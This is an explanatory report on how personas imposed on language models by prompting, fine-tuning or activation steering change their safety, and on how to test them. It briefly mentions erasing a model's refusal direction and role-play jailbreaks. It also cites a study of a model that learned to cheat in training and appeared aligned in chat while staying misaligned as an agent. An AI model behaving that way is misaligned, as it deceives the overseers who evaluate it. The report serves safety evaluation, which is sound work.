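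A model can adopt a persona deeply without becoming harmful. GPT-4.1, for example, deeply adopted the persona of the physicist Marie Curie with almost no value drift. No configuration showed large value drift without much adoption. These findings fit the prompting results of Li and colleagues, in which the character's meaning mattered, but they don't explain why a conscientious and agreeable persona became dangerous under steering.

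The results also vary by model. With the same system prompt for Voldemort, adoption depth was 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Maiya and colleagues found that personas fine-tuned through character training were harder to dislodge than prompted ones. Their models were much smaller than GPT-4.1 and their training was more thorough, so their finding need not conflict with the GPT-4.1 result.

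Berczi and colleagues describe Personascope as work in progress. They fine-tuned only one model, GPT-4.1, on two characters, Voldemort and Stalin. They took eight samples per question for most configurations and 32 for the four main Voldemort ones. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge changed the Voldemort scores only slightly and left the order of the methods much the same.

Berczi and colleagues didn't test activation steering, so Personascope can't show whether fine-tuning acts more like prompting or more like steering. To find out, researchers could fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on the conscientious and agreeable persona and compare the model's activations on harmful requests with those of the prompted and steered versions. A shift against the refusal direction would suggest that the trained persona shares some of the steered persona's risk. Researchers would still need to confirm this with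 the refusal test, because the shift didn't predict ASR for the combined personas on Llama.

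## Which imposition methods do current safety evaluations cover?

Suppose the furniture shop can't afford its own safety tests and looks for existing ones that cover its warm, conscientious assistant. The tests it finds will depend largely on how it imposed the persona. Academic researchers have mostly tested prompted personas. Companies that make large models describe each major release and its safety tests in a system card. Recent examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Other researchers test characters on consumer platforms from the outside, usually without knowing how the platform imposes them.

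In the table, "not reported" means there is no published result, although the company may have run the test privately. "Not tested" means the test doesn't cover the method. "Unknown" means the testers measured personas but couldn't tell which method produced them.

| Evaluation | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic studies of personas | Most studies | Some studies | A few studies |
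| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | Some system prompts, but no personas | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's system cards for 2026 Claude models | Harmful system prompts and the consumer app's own prompt | A variant with reduced safety training | None in the summary for Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI's check on customers' fine-tuned models | Not tested | 13 categories of harm, results not published | Not tested |
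| Personality settings in consumer assistants | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Outside tests of character platforms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Academic studies

Li and colleagues write that safety evaluations of personas "almost always study prompt-based personas alone", which is true of most studies described so far. The main exceptions are the role-play and warmth experiments, which tested fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues' own experiment, which tested steering. Test suites such as SteeringSafety cover steering in general, but they weren't designed to compare personas.

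Tests of prompted personas also have gaps, because most send only a single message. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that results change as a conversation goes on. At first, models with a prompted persona answered more harmful queries and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. Over the conversation, their refusal rate for harmful queries rose towards that of the models without a persona.

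In conversations that focused on the persona, however, the models refused more and more harmless queries as the chat went on, especially queries about real or fictional people. In conversations with a practical goal, which are closer to what the shop's customers want, the models often gave an explanation instead of a flat refusal. A test of first replies could therefore overstate the harm a persona causes late in a long chat and miss the growing refusal of harmless queries.

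### What system cards report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, users under 18, simulated conversations about mental health and many other subjects. Its sections on safety, robustness and alignment give no results for persona prompts, for versions fine-tuned by customers or for steered personas.

Some of the jailbreak tests may involve personas. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to break earlier GPT models, and role-play is a common way to do that. Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of these prompts across five categories, compared with 5.8% to 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts targeted its predecessors, but half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. The card groups the results by type of harm, so a reader can't tell how often Astra refused role-play prompts.

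Another test measured whether users could override instructions from the developer. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. This resistance helps a shop that worries about customers giving its support agent a harmful persona. It doesn't help if the developer's own persona makes the model unsafe, since a model that follows the developer closely will presumably keep to that persona too.

OpenAI reports how safety changes when the prompt includes a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. In simulated office work, it measured how often a model caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, with and without that policy.

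| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models and made little difference for Astra. A similar table could compare a model's results with no persona, a warm persona and a cynical persona.

Anthropic's evaluations come somewhat closer to testing personas. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 measures how susceptible the model is to harmful system prompts, and the model did slightly worse than before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares responses to harmful requests under the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, with responses through the API (the developer interface) without a system prompt. The first test covers developers who intend harm, and the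 second covers a prompt Anthropic wrote. Neither covers a prompt like the shop's, which the shop wrote itself without intending harm.

In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that child safety had room for improvement. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with both problems, but a developer who uses the model through the API and writes a persona prompt from scratch would not get those updates automatically. A companion app built this way could be less safe than claude.ai, even though both run the same model.

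For fine-tuning, the summary of the Opus 5.5 card describes a test on a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced safety training. Anthropic used this variant to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign if it didn't refuse. The test doesn't show whether a customer's persona training would weaken the model's safeguards.

Laboratories already have some of the tools for testing personas inside a model. The table of contents of Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists "Non-assistant persona sampling" under a follow-up investigation of deception. Anthropic used these personas to study what the assistant was doing, which is different from checking whether a persona a customer might choose is safe.

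These cards no longer describe the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said it had run extensive safety evaluations beforehand. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, and Google released three Gemini 4 models between November 10 and 18. Reporting on personas may have changed with these releases.

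### Fine-tuning services and built-in personalities

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI automatically tests each customer's model when a training job finishes. The tests cover 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence. If too many replies in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

Testing the finished model is more useful than only screening the training data. Qi and colleagues' "obedient agent" examples, for instance, weakened refusals but contained nothing that a filter for harmful text would catch. But a test that omits the customer's system prompt could still miss part of the danger.

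The 13 categories also leave out some of the known side effects of persona training. For example, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm could probably have passed the check despite their factual errors and sycophancy. The check will also cover fewer new models as OpenAI winds down its fine-tuning service. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own computers gets no such check unless they run one themselves.

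Consumer assistants have personas of their own, such as the friendly and cynical preset personalities that ChatGPT has offered. No company appears to have published safety results for each preset. This gap may affect more people than any other in the table, because users can switch personality without writing a prompt or knowing that the choice could affect the answers. The results on warmth are a specific reason to test the presets. A company could ask each one the same medical questions and count how often it agrees with a user's mistake.

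### Tests of character platforms

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) reports the largest outside test, which covered 16 platforms where users create characters and chat with those made by others. The most popular, character.ai, gets more than 100 million visits a month.

On each platform, the researchers picked the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random. They divided 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests, among each group of 100, or 50 per character. The questions were the harder ones in the collection and covered 16 subjects, from fraud to privacy. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some characters always open with a fixed line. An automatic judge rated the two answers together from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

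On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. The rate was just under 39% on the safest platform, LoveScape, and about 80% on the least safe, Joyland. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions, and all ten were below 25%.

It isn't clear how much of this 47-percentage-point gap comes from personas, because the platforms and the general-purpose models also differed in their underlying model, training and prompts. Wei and colleagues mention training, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as possible causes, but as outsiders they could not separate them. Asking each question twice may also have raised the platforms' rates, because an unsafe second answer could make the result unsafe even when the first answer was safe.

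If every character on a platform had a true rate of 65%, chance alone would put about 95% of their scores on 50 questions between 52% and 78%. On all 16 platforms, the spread of scores differed significantly from what chance would produce. Platforms can have hundreds of thousands of user-made characters, so fine-tuning a separate model for each would be impractical. The differences between characters therefore probably come mostly from their written descriptions, which a platform can add to the prompt. A platform may also have fine-tuned the model that all its characters share, so many of these personas could combine prompting and fine-tuning.

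The choice of characters also affects the result. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Characters allowed to produce adult content had higher unsafe rates on every platform that labelled them, even though the researchers didn't count adult content as unsafe. A character's occupation was the feature most widely linked to safety, while race made almost no difference. A platform that tested only a few typical characters could easily miss its more dangerous ones.

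Refusal rates would have been a poor measure of safety on these platforms. Refusals made up at most 28% of the safe answers on any platform, and usually far less. The rest avoided harm in other ways, perhaps by staying with the story or changing the subject.

Single questions also differ from the long, personal conversations that many people have with companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated users in crisis and measured how often a chatbot's replies were seriously harmful. It tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist). Replies were seriously harmful in 30% to 100% of trials when the user was having thoughts of harm, and in 70% to 100% when the user was planning it, depending on the simulated user.

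The problem persisted across all three Character.AI characters, which included personas as different as a therapist and a bully, so the cause may be something they share, such as the underlying model or the platform's general instructions. Such failures don't require a companion persona, since Grok, a general-purpose assistant, also reached 100% for every simulated user at the planning stage. Gemini, GPT and Claude had lower rates.

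*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) instead tested two neutral Character.ai companions, because characters such as "Alice the Bully" could have inflated the harm rates. Even so, in the type of reply where harm was most concentrated, 60.3% of the replies to users who expressed a risky intention were harmful. That figure excludes other types of reply, so it isn't an overall rate and can't be compared with the 65.1% above.

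Platforms seldom publish enough to identify how they impose personas. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), a partial exception, explains that character creators choose keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", which then condition the character's replies. It does not specify whether the keywords go into a prompt or act in some other way, and the platform may have changed since.

A safety evaluation can be useful without identifying how a persona was imposed. Based on assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, Common Sense Media concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that no one under 18 should use them. A parent can act on that without knowing how the personas work, but an engineer trying to fix a dangerous persona needs to know, because rewriting its description won't restore refusals the model lost during fine-tuning.

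### What do the rules require?

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, doesn't require a separate test for each way of imposing a persona. In the EU, the main duties fall on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the code is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk". Providers who sign it agree to assess risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to update their assessment when a significant change undermines it.

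The shop is a customer, but it could become a provider if it changes a model. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A rough calculation shows how far a persona falls below that threshold. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total was

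6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the shop fine-tunes every weight on 10,000 support dialogues of 500 tokens each, it uses

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is a millionth of the threshold. Prompting involves no training at all, and building a steering vector only requires running some sentences through the model. On paper, then, the duty depends on the method, because only fine-tuning could ever reach the threshold. In practice, none of the three would make the shop a provider.

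Even a modification large enough to exceed the threshold wouldn't necessarily require refusal testing. The AI Act's basic duties for providers cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. The Act adds safety evaluation for models with systemic risk, which it presumes starts at 10²⁵ training operations, about 14 times the number used for Llama-3.1-8B.

Laws on companion chatbots apply according to what the product does. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, operators must also provide reminders to take breaks and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. New York's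 similar law requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Does the imposition method matter? | Who must retest after a persona change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers of the most capable models who sign it | No | The provider, if the change significantly affects its risk assessment |
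| EU guidelines on modified models | Anyone whose modification crosses the compute threshold | Only fine-tuning could cross it | Usually no one, because persona training is far too small |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No | No specific duty to retest, but the self-harm protocol must stay in place |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | No | The same |

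Neither state law would apply to an ordinary furniture assistant. SB 243 exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, however warm they are. If the shop added a companion for lonely customers, it would need the self-harm protocol however it imposed the persona. Neither law requires an operator to repeat a safety test when it replaces a prompt with a steering vector, but the operator would still be responsible if the protocol stopped working.

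### Does it matter that few evaluations test steering?

It arguably doesn't matter if safety evaluations leave out personas imposed by activation steering. Customers of closed models normally can't steer them, and few products are known to use steering. People with open weights who want harmful answers can erase the direction in the model's activations that produces refusals, and safety-testing a vector that makes the model warmer wouldn't stop them.

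Most examples of steering outside research papers are demonstrations or tools. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model with an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. It brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and sometimes claimed to be the bridge, so it was arguably a steered persona in a consumer app. The company Goodfire later offered developers a service for steering open models. The free program llama.cpp, which runs open models on ordinary computers, can also load steering vectors, under the name "control vectors".

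It is unclear how common steered personas are in commercial products. No major companion app or customer-service product is publicly known to rely on them, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because outsiders can't easily detect steering and companies have little reason to announce it.

The argument about people who remove refusals on purpose also does not apply to well-meaning developers. A developer who adds a warmth vector wants to keep the refusals, and its customers have no access to the weights. The vector could still weaken refusals by accident, as Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector did. A developer who had read only the prompt results for the conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama would have had no warning of this.

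How useful it is to test steered personas depends on who is doing the testing. If a company keeps its model closed and never steers it, customers would learn little about the product from these tests. They would learn more from tests of ordinary persona prompts, since any customer can write one, and Li and colleagues found prompting more dangerous than steering on three of their four standard models. Companies that publish open weights can't foresee every steering vector that people will add, but they could test a few common traits and warn developers if the model's refusals turn out to be fragile.

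The developer who adds the vector is in the best position to test it, because only that developer knows the exact vector, coefficient, layers and system prompt. Neither the EU rules nor the two state laws specifically require that test.

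## How should a persona be tested when it can be imposed in several ways?

Suppose the furniture shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, with a system prompt that describes a warm, conscientious support assistant. The shop has also fine-tuned a copy of the model on support dialogues, and an engineer has proposed a steering vector for warmth and conscientiousness. The shop wants to know which of these it can safely release.

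The table lists the steps of a test and the basis for each. No one appears to have published a trial of the whole plan, so combining the steps this way is a judgement.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Build a version for each method | Evidence that safety can change with the method |
| Match persona strength on harmless prompts | Evidence that strength affects safety; judgement on how close is close enough |
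| Give each version its own control | Evidence that training and steering can weaken refusals without a persona |
| Send every version the same harmful requests | Standard statistics for the number of requests; judgement on which ones |
| Have people check the judge | Evidence that judges disagree and mislabel incoherent text |
| Test for harms that refusal rates miss | Evidence that persona training can cause them |
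| Set limits and decide on release | Judgement |
| Test again after a change | Evidence for most of the triggers; judgement on the schedule |

### Build the versions

The shop's system prompt also contains the returns policy, so some prompt will stay in place whichever method supplies the persona. The shop therefore writes a neutral prompt, which keeps the job and the policy but drops the personality, and builds four versions:

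- the original model with the persona prompt
- the fine-tuned model with the neutral prompt
- the fine-tuned model with the persona prompt
- the original model with the neutral prompt and the steering vector.

Three methods that can each be on or off give eight combinations, including the one with no persona. The shop can skip any combination it would never deploy. It can also test the steering vector alone first, and test it with the persona prompt only if it passes.

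All versions should aim at the same persona. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm prompts with warmth training, they reused the instructions for rewriting the training data in the system prompt. The shop can likewise use one list of traits to write its prompt, its training dialogues and the sentence pairs for its steering vector. Everything else, such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks each word) and the available tools, should match the planned product.

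### Match the personas on harmless prompts

The shop collects 100 ordinary customer messages and has every version reply to each one. Li and colleagues defined persona strength as the average rating, from −2 to 2, on the traits the persona changes. An assistant that scores 1.6 for conscientiousness and 1.2 for agreeableness has a strength of 1.4.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth without asking a judge. They used GPT-2, a small early language model, to calculate how probable a reply is after a phrase like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said":

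warmth = log P(reply | friend) − log P(reply | stranger)

If the two log probabilities are −80 and −84, the warmth score is 4. This score doesn't measure conscientiousness, so the shop still needs a judge for that.

The shop then adjusts the versions until their scores are close. It changes the coefficient for the steered version, and for the fine-tuned version it can save copies of the model during training and pick the one that matches best. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies over ten passes through their data and found that warmth rose most in the first two.

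It is best to choose these settings on half of the messages and check them on the other half. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to evaluate it, and acknowledge that this may make their results look slightly too good.

Sometimes no setting makes two methods express a persona equally strongly. When Tang and colleagues applied ordinary steering to original models, the models never expressed the unwanted traits as strongly as the fine-tuned models did, so the researchers couldn't compare the methods at equal strength. The published match on Llama was least close for the conscientious and agreeable persona. When the methods can't be matched, testers can try each one at several strengths and see whether one is more dangerous at all of them.

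A separate judge should score coherence, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests. A version that writes gibberish to ordinary customers has already failed, and its safety score would mean little.

### Give each version a control

Most of the controls below copy a version in everything but the persona.

| Control | Version it belongs to | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt of equal length | Persona prompt | The change comes from having a system prompt of that length |
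| Fine-tuning on matched data without a persona | Fine-tuned model | The change comes from further training |
| Random vectors of equal size, at the same layers | Steered model | The change comes from disturbing the activations |
| Sweep of steering coefficients | Steered model | The result appears only at one strength |

The neutral prompt should match the persona prompts in length and role. Li and colleagues' neutral prompt has 23 words, about half as many as their persona prompts. It also calls the model "a helpful AI assistant", while the published persona prompts begin "You are a person who". Some of the difference between their neutral and persona results could come from removing the assistant role. The shop can avoid this by keeping "You are a support assistant for a furniture shop" in both prompts and replacing the personality in the neutral one with, say, a description of the showroom.

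To make the matched training data, the shop can have a model rewrite its support dialogues in a plain style. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why this control matters, although the experiment involved bad advice and no persona. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions and another on subtly harmful answers to the same questions.

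| Model | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.1% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 78.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 62.3% |

The refusal rate of the model trained on harmful answers was 24.8 percentage points lower than the original model's and 16.3 points lower than its control's. Fine-tuning in general may account for the 8.5-point difference, but Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests, so that difference could be due to chance.

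Kaplan also repeated some of the training with a different random seed, and the results agreed within their margins of error. The shop should train its final version at least twice, since a single run can't show how much the results vary between runs.

The random vectors must match the full length of the two-trait vector. Yang and colleagues made their random control by shuffling the labels on the training examples before calculating the vector, so it comes from real activations but doesn't correspond to the concept. A vector made this way still needs rescaling to match the two-trait vector's length.

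A control helps the shop find the cause of a problem, but the shop should base the release decision on the version's own rate of unsafe answers. If fine-tuning doubles that rate, customers face the same danger whether the warmth or the training itself caused the increase.

### How many harmful requests?

Fifty requests are too few. If a version's true rate of unsafe answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows:

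p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Requests with no unsafe answer | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 380 | 0.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

Comparing two versions takes more requests than checking one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual two-sided 5% test, each version needs roughly

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

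Telling 4% from 8% takes 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 550 requests per version. Telling 4% from 20% takes only about 60, and telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,860. A test with Kaplan's 35 requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

The formula assumes that each version gets different requests. Sending both versions the same requests usually reduces the number needed, because the shop can then look only at requests where just one version answers unsafely. If 5% of requests get an unsafe answer only from the persona version and 1% only from the control, the shop needs about 290 requests to detect the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison.

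The shop settles on 600 requests. They should include both plain questions and role-play scenarios, since a customer can add a scenario to the shop's persona. They should also cover subjects outside the training dialogues, since the effects of fine-tuning can spread to those subjects. To measure over-refusal, the shop also sends 300 harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill woodworm in an oak table.

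These must be 600 different requests. If the shop writes 100 requests and uses six wordings of each, the answers to the six versions will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 600 prompts carry as much information as 600 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 171, independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times the usual ones. If they are three times as large, 600 replies carry as much information as about 67 independent ones.

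Repeating a deterministic run adds no evidence. At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token every time, so the same request gets the same reply, apart from small technical variations. Li and colleagues ran each prompted condition three times at this setting, and the rates barely changed. Their control with neutral examples produced 30,000 replies to only about 380 different requests.

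Suppose a version gives no unsafe answers to 380 requests, and the shop runs the same requests twice more. Treating the result as 0 out of 1,140 would lower the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers from 0.8% to 0.3%, although the shop has learned nothing new.

Repeating a request is useful at higher temperatures, where it can reveal that the request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, but it doesn't show how the model handles other requests. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variation in results. The shop also has reason to test at the product's temperature because its customers will get replies at that setting.

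### Check the judge

An automatic judge makes mistakes, and the shop needs to know how many. Li and colleagues compared three automated judges on 1,500 replies, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.665, slightly below the 0.71 of the three people who labelled 100 replies. The formula for kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label half of the replies unsafe, they will agree by chance 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.71 then means they agree on about 86% of replies.

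The human result shows only that the three people agreed with one another. The researchers take it as validation of their main judge, Llama Guard 3, but the paper doesn't report how often the people agreed with Llama Guard. Llama Guard matched the majority of the automated judges on 90.5% of replies, but it was one of the three judges voting, which raises that figure.

Judge errors matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, the measured rate of unsafe answers would be 3% even for a version that never gave one.

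Incoherent text is a particular problem when testing steered versions, because a safety classifier can label it unsafe. In one example from Li and colleagues, a steered model was asked for code that hides a database attack from a firewall. It wrote a garbled reply containing no code, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe.

The shop can have two people read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others, without knowing which version produced them, and label each one safe, unsafe or incoherent. The sample should include replies from every version, because a judge that works well on prompted replies may do worse on steered ones.

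A more consistent judge would barely reduce random variation. When Kaplan's judge scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. The shop should therefore spend its money on more requests once it has checked the judge for systematic errors.

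### Test for what refusals miss

A persona can pass a refusal test and still mislead customers. Researchers have already tried measures for four of the main gaps, and the shop can adapt them:

- For sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues asked factual questions with and without a false belief added, such as "I think the answer is London." The shop could ask whether a tall bookcase needs fixing to the wall, then ask again and add "I don't think it does."
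- For false claims, they scored answers to questions with known answers, and reworded medical exam questions as if the user were asking about a relative. The shop could ask about weight limits, materials and guarantees.
- For long conversations, *Persistent Personas?* tracked refusals of harmful and harmless queries as a conversation went on. The shop could send the same request at the start of a chat and again after ten ordinary messages.
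- For actions through tools, OpenAI counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized payments, in simulated office work. The shop could let the assistant issue refunds in a copy of its order system and count the wrong ones.

Each test needs the same controls as the test with harmful requests. On the factual questions, the shop should count declined answers separately. Otherwise, a version could look less accurate only because it attempts more of the difficult questions.

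Chat tests can't replace the tool test. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but its misaligned behaviour persisted when it acted as an agent.

### Read the results

Before running the tests, the shop judges how much harm it will accept and sets a limit for each one. In this example, the limits are 3% for unsafe answers to harmful requests, 10% for agreement with false beliefs and 2% for wrong refunds. All the results below are invented.

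| Version | Unsafe answers | Agreed with a false belief | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 8 of 600: pass | 28 of 400: pass | 0 of 50: more data |
| Fine-tuned, neutral prompt | 15 of 600: more data | 72 of 400: block | 0 of 50: more data |
| Fine-tuned, persona prompt | 30 of 600: block | 76 of 400: block | 1 of 50: more data |
| Steering vector, neutral prompt | 72 of 600: block | 36 of 400: more data | 4 of 50: block |

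The shop calculates a 90% confidence interval for each cell, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. The version passes that test if the whole interval is below the limit, and the result blocks release if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the shop needs more data. For example, 8 unsafe answers out of 600 give an interval of 0.8% to 2.4%, 15 give 1.6% to 3.8%, and 30 give 3.7% to 6.7%.

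The persona prompt is the best candidate, but the shop can't release it yet. Even with no wrong refunds in 50 attempts, the true rate of wrong refunds could be almost 6%. The shop needs 149 attempts without a wrong refund to show that the rate is below 2%, so it must run 99 more.

Testing the fine-tuned model with the neutral prompt on more harmful requests would waste money, because its agreement with false beliefs already rules it out. If its rate stayed at 2.5%, the shop would need about 2,600 requests to bring the whole interval below 3%.

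Fine-tuning and the persona prompt together produced more unsafe answers than their separate effects would predict. The original model with the neutral prompt gave 6 unsafe answers. The persona prompt alone added 2 and fine-tuning alone added 9. If these effects simply added up, the combination would give about 17 unsafe answers, but the shop found 30.

The shop can use the controls to decide what to fix. The model fine-tuned on plain dialogues agreed with 30 of the 400 false beliefs, compared with 72 for the warm model, so the warmth is probably the cause. The shop could add training dialogues in which the assistant corrects a customer kindly. Steering with random vectors produced an average of 65 unsafe answers, almost as many as the 72 produced with the persona vector. Changing the personality would therefore help little, and the shop should try a lower steering coefficient or give up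 steering.

A version has to pass every test, so adding tests doesn't make it easier for a dangerous version to pass. It does raise the chance that a safe version fails one by chance alone. The shop should also allow for chance if it searches many subjects for the one where a version did worst. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected their results for this kind of multiple comparison.

Some results should block release however rarely they occur. A single reply that helps a customer hurt someone may be enough, and the shop has to use its own judgment there, not a formula.

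### Test again after a change

A result applies only to the version the shop tested. The table lists the changes that call for a new test.

| Change | What to repeat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the persona | All tests on versions that use the prompt | Evidence: adding calmness to the careful persona made it much less safe |
| Model, including another size | Everything, starting with persona strength | Evidence: steering results differed between models |
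| Method, coefficient or training data | All tests on that version and its combinations | Evidence: each can change refusals |
| Reasoning switched on, off or shortened | Everything | Evidence: Kaplan's experiment below |
| New tool | The tool test | Judgement |
| New judge | Scoring of the stored replies | Judgement |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, because a developer may switch reasoning off just to save money. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in the medical training data, then asked each fine-tuned model new medical questions with reasoning on and off.

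| Harmful share of training data | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

A developer who tested the 75% model with reasoning on would have seen almost nothing wrong. These results come from one small model with deliberately bad training data, so a warm persona may not behave this way. But testing with reasoning both on and off is little extra work compared with the harm of missing a 40-point change.

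An organisation that uses a hosted model also has to watch for the provider's updates. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A short monthly test can catch large changes of this kind. The shop should first run it twice on the unchanged model, as Kaplan did, to see how much the results vary by chance. With 60 requests, the test would probably detect a rise in unsafe answers from 4% to 20%, but it would usually miss a rise to 8%.
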